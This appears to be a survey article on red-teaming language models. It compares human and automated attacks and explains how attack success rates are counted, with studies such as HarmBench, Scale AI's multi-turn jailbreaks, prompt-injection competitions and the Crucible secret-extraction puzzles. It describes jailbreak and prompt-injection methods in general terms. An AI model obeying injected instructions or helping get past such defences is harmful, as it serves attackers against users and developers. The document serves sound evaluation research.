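# Automated and human red-teaming of language models: coverage, reproducibility and the comparability of reported results

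## What red-teaming a language model involves and how success is counted

Red-teaming a language model means attacking it to find out when it produces what it should refuse, such as working instructions for a crime, abuse of a group of people, or private details from its training text. The name comes from Cold War simulations that the United States military ran in the 1960s to anticipate Soviet threats, according to *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024). Computer security later adopted the term for attacks that an organisation orders against its own systems. For language models, Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, use it to mean eliciting undesirable behaviour from a model by interacting with it, typically in a dialogue.

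The red-teamer can be a person typing into a chat window or a program, which is often itself a language model. Either way, papers tend to report the result as one percentage, the attack success rate (ASR). Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found an ASR in 66 of them. A good part of the disagreement about red-teaming depends on what the ASR is a percentage of.

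### The parts of a test

The target model is the language model, or product built on one, that is under attack. A product usually adds filters and extra instructions around the model, so testing the product can give different results from testing the bare model. The attacker is the person or program that writes the messages sent to the target model.

A goal is one harmful request or forbidden behaviour that the attacker tries to elicit, and a benchmark is a list of goals. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used list of 510 goals, 400 text-only and 110 with an image, sorted into seven kinds of harm that include cybercrime, misinformation, harassment and copyright violation. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues started from the usage policies of four AI companies and wrote goals that most reasonable people would not want a public model to fulfil.

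A judge, human or automated, then decides whether a response counts as a success. In the papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 39 used a classifier trained to recognise unsafe text, 35 used a language model, 14 searched the response for stock phrases of refusal, and 13 used human annotators; many combined several of these. The choice of judge affects the measured success rate. A rule that searches for refusal phrases counts any reply without them as a success, including a joke or nonsense. When Wan and colleagues applied eight judges to identical responses, produced by one attack on two models, the success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%.

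An automated attack may also use a judge during the run to measure whether its attempts are getting closer to success. If the same judge then produces the published score, the attack has been optimized against that judge, and some of the reported successes may be attempts that the judge wrongly marked as successful. Mazeika and colleagues found this practice in several earlier papers and recommend using a separate judge for the final count.

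The attempt budget is the number of responses, turns, restarts or minutes the attacker gets for each goal. The threat model states what the attacker wants, can see and may do. An attacker with a copy of the model's internal parameters can run searches that a customer with a chat window cannot, so that attacker's success is rather weak evidence of what a chat service's customers could do. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter version of the threat model with three components: the criteria for success, a distribution from which the goals come, and the conditions that bind the attacker. The distribution is unusual because it treats the benchmark as a sample. The ASR then becomes an estimate for a wider set of goals, which the tester must specify.

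### One session by hand and one by program

Human and automated red-teaming both took their present form in 2022. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, collected 38,961 attacks from 324 crowdworkers in the United States. The crowdworkers attacked assistants of three sizes, some with no particular safety measure and others with one of three safety measures. The largest comparable public set of human attacks before then held about 5,000 conversations.

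*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, a DeepMind paper by Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), used a language model as the attacker. The model wrote half a million opening questions, and a chatbot with 280 billion parameters answered them. A classifier then flagged 3.7% of the answers as offensive, which gave the team 18,444 failures.

In the simplest version of that experiment, the attacker model never saw the chatbot's answers, but later tools let it read them. In the generic automated loop, the attacker model writes a message, the target model replies, and the judge scores the reply. The attacker then either revises its approach and writes again or stops. An attack is multi-turn when the messages belong to one conversation and each is written in view of the earlier replies. *PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024) describes such a loop in the software that Microsoft's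 red team uses. Its account of testing the company's Phi-3 models is a useful comparison with a session from the Anthropic study.

| Stage | Human session (Ganguli and colleagues) | Automated run (Lopez Munoz and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first message | The worker picks a topic and writes a short description of the plan | The operator writes the objective and chooses the attacker model, the target model and the judge |
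| Each turn | The worker writes a message; the assistant returns two replies, and the worker picks the more harmful one | The attacker model writes a message in view of the conversation so far; the target model returns a reply |
| Judging | The worker rates the whole conversation from 0 to 4 once it is over | A scoring model checks every reply for the forbidden output |
| Stopping | The instructions ask for four turns without enforcing them; most conversations have one to four | The run ends with a success or at the turn limit, five or eight in the Phi-3 tests |
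| What remains | A transcript, a rating, and the worker's choice between replies at each turn | A stored record of every turn and every score |

The human session has no fixed goal in the sense defined above. Workers chose their own topics, with five conversations per paid task, and the study deliberately left "harmful" undefined. Workers also judged their own attacks, and may have had reasons to be generous or strict. The two replies per turn affect the budget too because, as Ganguli and colleagues note, they give the worker twice as many chances to catch a bad response.

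People who read the same conversation often disagreed about whether the attack had worked. The Anthropic team had three reviewers rate 1,000 of the finished conversations again. Agreement among the reviewers and the original worker, measured by Fleiss's kappa (1 means perfect agreement, 0 no more than chance would give), was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 after the team reduced the ratings to yes or no. The paper calls this poor to fair.

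In the automated run, the judge's errors affect the conversation itself, because its verdicts determine whether the attacker stops or tries again. If the judge wrongly flags a response on the second turn, the run ends and counts as a success. If it misses a successful attack, the attacker revises an approach that had already worked.

### Counting successes

Suppose a test has n goals and allows at most K responses for each. Write qᵢ for the i-th goal, yᵢₜ for the target model's response to it on attempt t, and J(qᵢ, yᵢₜ) for the judge's verdict, which is 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. The common definition, which Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, set out, is then

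**ASR = (number of goals i for which J(qᵢ, yᵢₜ) = 1 for at least one t ≤ K) ÷ n**

A goal counts once, whether one response to it succeeds or all of them do, so the attacker can stop after the first success without changing the result. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name "attack success rate" suggests a fraction of attacks, while this metric is a fraction of goals.

Counting successes by goal and by attempt can give very different rates. In a hypothetical test, a team makes four attempts at each of 50 goals, so the target model produces 200 responses. The judge finds exactly one success on each of ten goals and none on the other forty. The success rate is 10 ÷ 50, or 20%, by goal and 10 ÷ 200, or 5%, by attempt. Both calculations are correct, and an abstract could report either figure as the attack success rate (ASR).

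A reader who has only one of the figures cannot work out the other. If the same ten successes had fallen on just three goals (four, four and two), the rate by attempt would still be 5%, but the rate by goal would be 6%. Early stopping also changes the rate by attempt. If the attacker in the original example succeeded on the second attempt at each of the ten goals and stopped there, the run would take 180 responses instead of 200. The rate by attempt would rise to about 5.6%, while the rate by goal would stay at 20%. With a budget of one attempt per goal, both rates would have been 0%, so a larger budget can raise an ASR without any improvement in the attack.

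Multi-turn attacks make it unclear what counts as an attempt. A conversation in which the target model replies five times can count as one attempt or five. Some studies also set separate limits on turns and on restarts, in which the attacker abandons the conversation and starts a new one. "Ten attempts per goal" could therefore mean ten replies in one conversation or ten whole conversations, which put very different amounts of pressure on the target model.

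Some published definitions of ASR differ from the goal-level formula. Wan and colleagues describe it as the proportion of attempts that succeed. Mazeika and colleagues define it, for a given goal, as the percentage of test cases that elicit the behaviour, where a test case is one finished prompt from the attacker. If the attacker supplies one test case per goal and the target model answers it once, averaging this percentage over the goals gives the same number as the formula above with K = 1. With several test cases per goal, the average and the formula can give different results.

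The founding studies did not count success by goal either. The crowdworkers rated about 35% of their own attacks as successful, where each attack was a conversation on a topic the worker chose. The DeepMind figure of 3.7% is a share of single questions. The target models, judges and units all differ, so these figures don't show that people attack ten times as well as programs.

### Coverage, repeatability and reproducibility

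Coverage is how much of the space of possible failures a test reaches, counted by kind of harm, kind of tactic or part of the system. An ASR does not measure this, however carefully it is counted. In an early example, Perez and colleagues trained an attacker model by rewarding it for drawing offensive replies. When they relaxed the penalty that kept it close to its starting point, it drew such replies more than 40% of the time, over ten times the rate of the untrained version. But 78% of its questions contained the same word, so most of its attacks exploited the same weakness.

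Human red-teamers also leave gaps in coverage. Anthropic's crowdworkers submitted nearly 39,000 attacks, and none concerned the models' ability to write code, although the training data included code. The instructions had not mentioned this ability, and apparently no one thought to test it.

The three ways of counting coverage can also give different results for the same test. A program that applies one tactic to all 510 HarmBench goals covers many kinds of harm but only one kind of tactic, while a specialist who spends a week on one goal may try many kinds of tactic but cover only one kind of harm.

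A result is repeatable if the same team gets it again by running the same test. It may well not, because language models usually choose their words partly at random, and because companies change their models while customers are using them, sometimes from one day to the next, as Derczynski and colleagues observe. A result is reproducible if another team can get it by working from what the first team published. This depends on disclosure as much as on the model, since the second team needs the goals, the budget, the target model's settings, the judge and its exact instructions, and the rule for turning verdicts into a rate. Chouldechova and colleagues found that definitions of ASR in the literature they read were often ambiguous and that the released code often left out the calculation.

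A test can be repeatable without being reproducible. A team with a private judge and a fixed version of the target model may get the same figure each time it runs the test, but nobody outside the organization can check it.

### What a framework bundles

Researchers who publish an attack often release code with it, called the reference implementation. This code tends to suit only the experiments in the paper, and Derczynski and colleagues write that many such attacks need significant modification before they run in a general setting. A framework is a software package that does this work once for many users by bundling attacks, connections to target models and judges. Examples are PyRIT, garak, promptfoo and HarmBench. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes HarmBench as both a framework and a benchmark, with its own threat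 model, classification of behaviours and scoring procedure.

The packages contain roughly the same parts under different names. In garak, which is largely developed by NVIDIA, the target model is a "generator", an attack aimed at one kind of weakness is a "probe", and a judge is a "detector". A "buff" alters the prompts or the model's settings, for instance by paraphrasing, and a "harness" runs all of these parts together. PyRIT has "targets" and "scorers", "datasets" of ready-made prompts and templates, "converters" that translate or otherwise change a message, a "memory" that stores every exchange, and "orchestrators" that combine the rest into an attack. PyRIT also uses targets to connect to the attacker model and to a model that serves as judge.

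To offer a published attack, the framework's developers usually have to reimplement it to fit these parts. PyRIT has orchestrators for PAIR, TAP and Crescendo, three well-known attacks that differ in how the attacker revises its messages. Lopez Munoz and colleagues present this as a way to make it easier for security staff to test against current methods, which it does. But a user who selects "PAIR" from a menu is running a reimplementation of PAIR, with whatever budget, judge and default settings came with the package.

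### Three views

Writers on red-teaming differ over how far to trust manual and automated methods, but their positions are not always opposed. Perez and colleagues offered their method as a complement to manual testing, and *DAMAGeR*, a conference tutorial by Nagireddy, Feffer and Baldini (2025), argues for a balance of manual and automatic work. Still, three views recur.

- Human attackers find what programs miss, as when the experts in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) achieved a markedly higher ASR in multi-turn chat than six automated attacks did.
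- Automation covers more of the possible failures than people can and lets a team rerun a test, often enough, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), to estimate how likely a given failure is.
- The success rates that people quote for either approach often cannot be compared, Chouldechova and colleagues argue, because they estimate different quantities or measure the intended one badly.

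## The case for human red-teamers

A developer who adds a defence to a language model, such as extra training to refuse or a filter on its replies, usually tests it by running published automated attacks, and reports a low attack success rate (ASR) if they fail. Advocates of human red-teaming accept the number but argue that it could mean either that the defence is strong or that the automated attacks are weak, in which case a person with a chat window might still get past the defence.

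### Why a person might succeed where a program fails

A program usually applies one method until its budget runs out. A person can work out why the target model refused, drop the approach and try something unrelated. People may also know the subject. A trained chemist can tell whether an answer would work or merely sounds plausible, and can ask the follow-up question that a partial answer invites. And people converse, as ordinary users of chatbots do and as most misusers presumably do too. For this last reason *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, by Nathaniel Li, Ziwen Han and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, calls single-message testing an insufficient threat model. (A jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse.)

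Some models used as automated attackers also refuse to write certain attacks. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), a benchmark in which language models attack AI agents over several turns, lists this among its limitations and notes that people don't have this restriction. A laboratory with access to a model that never had safety training can avoid the problem, so it probably matters most for outside testers.

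According to Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, researchers based their expectations about attacking language models on their experience with image classifiers, where algorithms that need little computation easily outperform people. An image is a grid of numbers, so a program can adjust each number slightly in whichever direction increases the classifier's error. Text comes in discrete units, and a small change of wording can shift a model's reply in ways that are hard to predict, so a program has no reliable direction to follow. Nasr and colleagues therefore think that attacking language models is closer to ordinary computer security, where people use tools but find most new attacks through their own ingenuity.

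If a program gets harmful instructions out of a model, the model is vulnerable, regardless of who else has tried. The argument for human red-teamers concerns the program's failed attacks, which are evidence of safety only to the extent that the program is a capable attacker.

### The Scale AI experiment

In the summer of 2024, Li and colleagues tested the argument on four defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. They used 240 goals from HarmBench, leaving out those about copyright. Two of the defences, RR and CYGNET, intervene in the model's internal activity when it starts to produce harmful content. LAT trains the model against disturbances to its internal states, and DERTA trains it to refuse even partway through a harmful answer. All the systems were open except CYGNET, which was a closed commercial system.

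The attackers were professionals, and nearly all of them had already tested at least three leading language models before release. At least six people worked on each defence. They used a chat interface, had no access to the model's internals or output probabilities, and could not edit its earlier replies. They could choose among three settings for how randomly the model picked its words.

Each goal went through the following steps:

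1. One red-teamer had 30 minutes to attack and then rated the result as failed, partially successful or fully successful.
2. After a partial success, a second red-teamer started from scratch, with another 30 minutes and no knowledge of the first attempt.
3. A reviewer checked every attack rated fully successful. If the reviewer rejected it, a third red-teamer tried, and a second reviewer checked that attempt.
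4. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model acting as a judge with HarmBench's instructions, made a final check and could only remove successes.

Li and colleagues ran six automated attacks at the default settings in HarmBench's software. Four of them (AutoDAN, GPTFuzzer, PAIR and Zero-Shot) needed only the model's replies, while GCG and AutoPrompt also used its internal parameters. The paper reports an ASR for each attack and a combined ASR, which counts a goal as achieved if any of the six attacks succeeded on it.

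| Defence | People | Six programs combined | Best single program | Average time per human success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% | 5.4% (PAIR) | 13.9 minutes |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 5.8% (PAIR) | 17.3 minutes |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | 35.0% (GCG) | 12.6 minutes |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% (from an earlier paper) | 0% (from an earlier paper) | 16.5 minutes |

On the three open defences, people succeeded more often than the combined programs, by 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points. The largest gap was on LAT, where people achieved about 181 of the 240 goals and the programs achieved 24. Anyone who had tested LAT only with these programs would have thought it resisted nearly all attacks.

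Automated attacks also didn't reliably predict which defence people would find hardest to break. CYGNET resisted automated attacks better than RR did, but the red-teamers broke it more often. Success rates didn't predict how long a successful attack took either. The red-teamers broke RR least often, but their successful attacks on it took less time than those on LAT or CYGNET.

After the tests, several red-teamers reported that a tactic they had relied on against one defence was nearly useless against the next, and that they had looked for another. This is the adaptability that the general argument predicts, although the evidence comes from an optional survey. Some of the defended models also refused harmless questions so often that one red-teamer said they would avoid using any of them, a problem that an ASR does not measure.

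In a second test, Li and colleagues applied RMU, a machine unlearning method, to the same Llama model. Unlearning is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model instead of training the model to withhold it. They rewrote 43 multiple-choice biosecurity questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, as open questions. The red-teamers' success rate at recovering answers was 25.6 percentage points higher than that of the six programs combined and 39.6 points higher than that of the best program.

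That result took far more work. The red-teamers had no technical training in biosecurity, and 30 minutes per question was too short, so the team removed the limit and stopped after 240 hours in total, or about five and a half hours per question. Successful submissions took 20.5 minutes on average. The human success rate was still lower than on any of the HarmBench defences, and Li and colleagues suspect that an attacker would need expertise in the field. That would support the claim that domain knowledge matters, but the study had no comparison group of biologists.

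The team published the successful attacks as Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ), a dataset of 537 conversations containing 2,912 prompts. Each entry gives the main tactic, the time taken, the randomness setting and the red-teamer's comments. The published version omits the models' replies and many of the conversations about biological, chemical and cyber threats. The dataset is partly meant to help developers build programs that attack as people do, so the advantage human red-teamers showed might not last.

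### How much of the gap is due to people

The experiment replaced programs with human attackers, but it also gave the humans several turns where the programs had one. PAIR and some of the other programs revise their message between attempts, but the finished attack is a single message. Of the successful human submissions on HarmBench, 91.62% took more than one turn.

The rates in the table imply about 685 human successes across the four defences, of which roughly 57 took one turn. The programs, limited to one turn, succeeded on about 208 goals across only three defences. The red-teamers had no reason to stop at one turn, so 57 doesn't show how many goals they could have achieved under that limit, which Li and colleagues suggest imposing in future work. Still, the figures are consistent with much of the human advantage coming from multi-turn conversation, which a program can also use.

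Li and colleagues did not test Crescendo, an automated attack that proceeds over several turns and was close to the human threat model, because nobody had released code for it when they ran their tests. That is a fair reason, but it means that their comparison does not include the obvious automated alternative to a human conversing with the model.

Other differences matter less, or favoured the programs:

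- *Several tries.* Up to three people could work on a goal. But the second and third stepped in only under particular conditions, and the combined automated figure gave the machines six tries of their own.
- *Default settings.* Nobody tuned the programs to the defence in front of them, whereas the red-teamers adjusted as they went. This probably cost the programs a good deal.
- *Access.* GCG and AutoPrompt could use the model's internal parameters, which the people never saw.
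- *Judging.* GPT-4o threw out between 6% and 12% of the attacks that human reviewers had already approved. An automated attack needed GPT-4o and one human reviewer to agree. Li and colleagues designed this to keep the human figure conservative, and it seems to have done so.
- *The closed system.* They ran no automated attacks on CYGNET. The zeros come from the paper that introduced it, whose tests may have used different background instructions, so the 70-point gap on CYGNET is not a measured difference.

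Li and colleagues are more careful than people who cite their headline result. They write that the results "should not be viewed as a one-to-one comparison with automated attacks". They also say they have not shown that human red-teaming is superior, and that an analysis with equal costs might give a different result.

Later work supports them on one of the defences, RR, which comes from a method known as circuit breakers. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked circuit breakers with a program whose attacker model was given the description of the defence and made five attempts in each of 32 sessions per goal. The program updated the model's parameters according to how well the attempts scored. It succeeded on 100% of HarmBench goals, compared with 8.3% for six ready-made programs and 51.7% for people in 2024. The budgets and judging differed, so these figures don't establish whether the program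 or people were the stronger attacker, but the 100% result does show that a program can break RR.

The Scale AI result remains a sound warning about the tests developers were running in 2024, which missed most of what a competent person could find in half an hour. It is much weaker evidence about how human and automated red-teaming compare in general.

### People against a program that adapts

*The Attacker Moves Second* mainly re-tested twelve published defences with attacks that adapt to each one. Part of that work was a public competition with 40 challenges, $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants.

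The challenges used prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material, such as an email or a web page, that an AI agent will read while working for someone else. Each challenge paired a user's legitimate task with a harmful action that the planted text had to cause. Participants wrote one text at a time, watched the agent reason and act on it, then tried again. They didn't know which model they were facing or whether it had a defence. Shorter successful texts scored more points, to encourage participants to keep refining them.

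The automated attack was an evolutionary search. A language model generated variations on earlier attempts, another model scored them from 1 to 10, and the program kept the promising ones and repeated the cycle for up to 800 queries. When the defence was a filter, the program also received the filter's confidence score, which gave it better information than the participants had.

People and the search program both attempted the same 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the search program succeeded on 69% of them. People collectively also needed fewer queries.

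Pooling makes a large difference here. If each person who tries a challenge has a chance p of solving it, and m people try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

**1 − (1 − p)ᵐ**

If 20 people each have only a 20% chance of success, independently of one another, the chance that at least one succeeds is almost 99%, so a group of mediocre attackers can look unbeatable. The search program ran once per scenario. Its results varied a lot from run to run, so Nasr and colleagues expect that several runs would have improved its performance significantly.

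Individually, people did about as well as the program. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them scored 75%, beating the program by about two scenarios, and the other two scored below the program. Unlike the program's, their effort varied from scenario to scenario.

A company releasing a product to the public can use the pooled figure to judge whether somebody will break it, because the many people who try will include some skilled attackers. The individual scores are more relevant to an employer choosing between one more red-teamer and one more program, but they show no clear advantage for either.

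The competition's detailed results call for some caution. Nasr and colleagues write that competitors defeated every challenge, yet for one filter they report a success rate against GPT-5 of 0.0% per submission at two settings, with the filter and without it. A handful of successes among thousands of submissions could round to zero, so this isn't necessarily a contradiction. In several other cases the success rate was higher with the defence in place. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, it rose from 28.8% to 43.7% with a defence called Spotlighting. The defence seems unlikely to have made the model that much weaker. The people who attacked the defended version were probably more skilled or had more practice, and such differences are a standing problem with rates from open competitions.

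Nasr and colleagues conclude that human attacks are, at least for now, a valuable complement to automated ones. They advise companies to tell their red-teamers how the defences work. They also advise researchers who propose a defence to spend some time trying to break it by hand, since the designer is often best placed to find its weaknesses.

### What public competitions add

Other competitions have been much larger. The security company Gray Swan ran one with the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in March and April 2025, with $171,800 in prizes. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, across 44 kinds of harmful behaviour, of which 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account, describes the task as getting AI agents to violate their deployment policies.

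The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, helped to analyse the data from a later competition on Gray Swan's platform. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports more than 250,000 attack attempts by over 400 people on 13 leading models, with at least one successful attack against every model. CAISI values such events because human competitors keep changing their methods, as real adversaries do, while a fixed set of known attacks goes out of date. In an earlier post on agent hijacking, CAISI argued that tests need to adapt and that allowing repeated attempts may give more realistic results.

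*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the full paper on the later competition, reports that 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 distinct attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. An attack generally counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply to the user showed no sign of it.

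The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The same data give far higher rates when counted by scenario, as in the goal-level ASR. Participants found at least one working attack on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios (35.1%), and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

Successes also kept coming at a roughly constant rate as attempts accumulated over three weeks. The rate should have fallen if people had been using up a limited stock of weaknesses. A test that stops after a fixed number of hours may therefore find far less than the same people would have found by continuing.

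A few skilled participants accounted for a disproportionate share of the successes. Dziemian and colleagues found five families of nearly identical attacks that worked in several scenarios. One person supplied every attack in the largest family, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, and three other people supplied the next three families. A company that hires half a dozen testers is unlikely to hire the person behind the largest family. "Human red-teaming" can therefore mean anything from a very strong test to a weak one, depending on who takes part, and readers can tell little about a test's strength from the number of participants.

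These competitions support only part of the case for people. They show people adapting from one attempt to the next, but not wearing a model down over a conversation, because each attack was a single planted text, with no further contact between attacker and agent. Participants also knew more than a real attacker normally would, including the conversation so far and the exact action they had to trigger. The competition did not compare people with programs, but *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attacker model trained at OpenAI has since found more working attacks on the competition's scenarios than the human participants did.

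### What human testing costs

The main argument against relying on people is expense. Li and colleagues estimate that human red-teaming costs orders of magnitude more than automated attacks, and suggest that this is why most developers of defences use only automated ones. In their study, the 181 successful attacks on LAT took an average of 17.3 minutes each, or about 52 hours in total. That excludes failed attempts, the reviewers' time and the other three defences. Testing a new version of the model would require most of that work again.

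The Scale AI team's thirty-minute limit is also short for the field. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, only 38 of which relied on people, and found time limits from thirty minutes to two weeks. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker could take longer and would usually care about a few goals instead of 240.

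*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a bug bounty, a standing offer of payment for successful attacks. Participants attacked a set of filters on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that were intended to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They looked for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that would get detailed answers to all ten test questions. An estimated 183 people spent about 4,720 hours trying, an average of about 26 hours each, and the paper presents the outcome as evidence that the filters can withstand sustained human attack. If people find attacks that programs miss, then withstanding this much human effort should be stronger evidence that the filters work than withstanding a suite of automated attacks.

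But the amount of effort is uncertain. The team inferred the hours from usage logs and checked them against a survey of participants, and the 90% interval runs from 3,242 to 7,417 hours. In the follow-up, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), participants reported their own development time. Its query count included only users whose messages the filters had blocked more than 5% of the time, on the assumption that the others might have been using the access for something else. An automated red-teaming program's log would record both time and queries exactly.

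Prize money per success is a misleading measure of what competitions cost, though it makes them look cheap by comparison. It was under $3 in the 2025 Gray Swan challenge and under $5 in the one that CAISI helped to analyse. Prizes don't pay every participant for their time, and in the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, at most 47 of more than 500 participants could have won anything. Many successes are also small variations on one another. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which estimates the dollar cost of breaking several models, makes a related point about dividing total spending by the number of successes. An attacker needs only one success, and the first is harder to find when the hundreds on record are variants of a single idea than when they are separate weaknesses.

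A fair test of human red-teamers against multi-turn programs would give both the same goals, judge and budget. As of October 2026, no published study seems to do this. *MT-JailBench* (2026) comes close on the automated side, comparing multi-turn programs under a common limit of ten interactions with the target model, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts. Some programs depended heavily on a larger budget, while Crescendo, the one missing from the Scale AI experiment, was comparatively stable.

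Adding people to such a test would require deciding what to hold equal. A limit on messages favours people, who can think for several minutes before each one. A limit on time favours programs, which can send hundreds of messages while a person composes a few, and a limit on money probably favours them more. Nasr and colleagues likewise warn against comparing the number of attempts before a first success, because each attempt takes much more work for a person than for a program.

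## The case for automated red-teaming

The first argument for automation is that human testing is slow. If a company changes its model every month and a round of human testing takes weeks, the results will usually describe a version that customers no longer use. A program can repeat the whole test overnight. Wallace and colleagues add that human exercises take so long to design and run that they produce too few attacks to train a model on. Their employer, OpenAI, still uses manual methods as well as automated and mixed ones, and hopes that more powerful AI will find more of its models' mistakes.

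Programs can also make more attempts than people can. Suppose each attempt at an attack has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of working on the target model. A person who makes 20 attempts has about a 2% chance of seeing it work, while a program that makes 3,000 has about a 95% chance. A real attacker might well run the program, so a test that stops at 20 attempts can make the model look safer than it is. But the calculation assumes that every attempt has some chance of working, and extra attempts don't help if the program's method can never work on the target model.

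Automation can also spare people some unpleasant work. People who test whether a model will write abuse or describe methods of self-harm have to read a lot of both. A program can do most of that reading, though someone still has to check its verdicts.

### The Crucible data

Advocates of automation tend to cite figures from Crucible, a free website of AI security puzzles. Its owner, Dreadnode, is a security company that now offers its own automated red-teaming agent. In a typical puzzle, the target model is told to protect a secret string, called a flag, and the user has to extract it. Users can type into a chat window or send messages from a program, using sample code that Crucible supplies.

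Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 of these challenges over 400 days. They report success rates of 69.5% for automated approaches and 47.6% for manual ones.

Both figures use one user's work on one challenge, rather than a single attempt, as the unit. That work counts as a success if the user ever solved the challenge, however many attempts it took. Fewer than 2% of all attempts succeeded. The measure resembles the goal-level attack success rate (ASR), but users had no fixed attempt budget and stopped when they solved the challenge or gave up.

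Crucible did not record whether a person or a program had written a message, so Mulla and colleagues had to infer it. They grouped each user's messages on a challenge into sessions, starting a new one after any gap of more than five minutes. In the clear cases, a session with more than 1,000 messages, or more than 40 within a minute, counted as automated, and one with ten or fewer counted as manual. They used these labels and 159 hand-checked sessions to train a classifier on features such as the regularity of the timing. They then had Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o read the sessions that the classifier flagged as suspicious.

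The final count was 868 automated sessions out of 19,823. The paper describes the last step as a majority rule, but also states that one model's classification was enough. The second rule would give at least 881 automated sessions, the number that GPT-4o flagged. Mulla and colleagues accept that their method probably labels some manual sessions as automated.

A user's effort on a challenge was counted as automated if it included at least one automated session. Of the 347 automated efforts, 160 were purely automated and succeeded 76.9% of the time, while 187 mixed automated and manual sessions and succeeded 63.1% of the time. According to the abstract, 5.2% of users used automation. This figure seems to be a share of efforts rather than people, because adding up the users on each challenge gives 6,627 efforts, and 347 is 5.2% of that total.

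### Did automation cause the higher success rate?

Users chose whether to automate, and those who did probably differed from the rest in ways that affect the comparison. They could write code and cared enough about the puzzle to do so, while the manual group included many people who barely tried. The median user made 18 attempts across all challenges, and 41.1% of users solved none of them.

Automated users did not pick easier challenges, so challenge selection does not explain the difference in success rates. Applying the manual success rate on each challenge to the mix of challenges that automated users attempted gives about 48%, almost the same as the actual manual rate.

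The amount of effort is a much better candidate. Mulla and colleagues report an average of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual session. These can't be averages per session, because 868 sessions averaging 472.5 attempts would contain nearly twice as many attempts as the whole dataset. Read as averages per user and challenge, they match the total almost exactly. On that reading, the two groups compare as follows.

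| | Manual only | Any automation |
|---|---|---|
| Efforts (one user on one challenge) | 6,280 | 347 |
| Share solved | 47.6% | 69.5% |
| Average attempts per effort | 8.0 | 472.5 |
| Attempts for each challenge solved | about 17 | about 680 |
| Median time to solve | 1.5 minutes | 11.6 minutes |

The automated group made 59 times as many attempts per challenge as people did and solved 1.46 times as large a share of the challenges. Measured by solves per attempt, people appear about 40 times as efficient.

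An advocate of automation can fairly reply that its whole point is that a program can easily make hundreds of attempts. One automated session in the paper succeeded on its 614th message, long after most people would have given up. But this result is partly due to the labelling rules, which counted any session of ten messages or fewer as manual. Someone who lost interest after three tries therefore added a failure to the manual group, though quick successes also went to that group, whether or not a script had produced them. As a result, the data can't show how the same users would have done if they had kept going by hand.

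Mulla and colleagues recommend combining human ideas with automated execution. That may be good advice, but in their data mixed efforts succeeded less often than purely automated ones. Users may have switched methods when they were stuck, in which case the mixed group contains the harder cases. Because users chose their own methods, it is difficult to attribute the lower success rate to mixing, or the 22-point gap to automation.

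The puzzles also suited programs. Crucible checked cryptographically whether each flag was right, so a program could try hundreds of variations and detect a success immediately. A test for harmful content usually depends on a fallible judge, and more attempts create more chances for a false success. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless responses as successes, independently each time, a program that fails 100 times has a 63% chance of recording at least one success. The advantage of persistence on Crucible may not carry over to such tests.

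### Who was faster

Successful manual efforts took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for successful automated ones. The paper reports that manual efforts were 5.2 times faster, but the ratio of these medians is nearly eight.

Mulla and colleagues caution against reading too much into this result. A user who can solve a puzzle by hand in five minutes has no reason to write a program, so users mostly automate puzzles they couldn't solve in the first few tries. The recorded time also started with the user's first message, so it excluded time spent writing code beforehand, and it included breaks, even nights when nobody was working.

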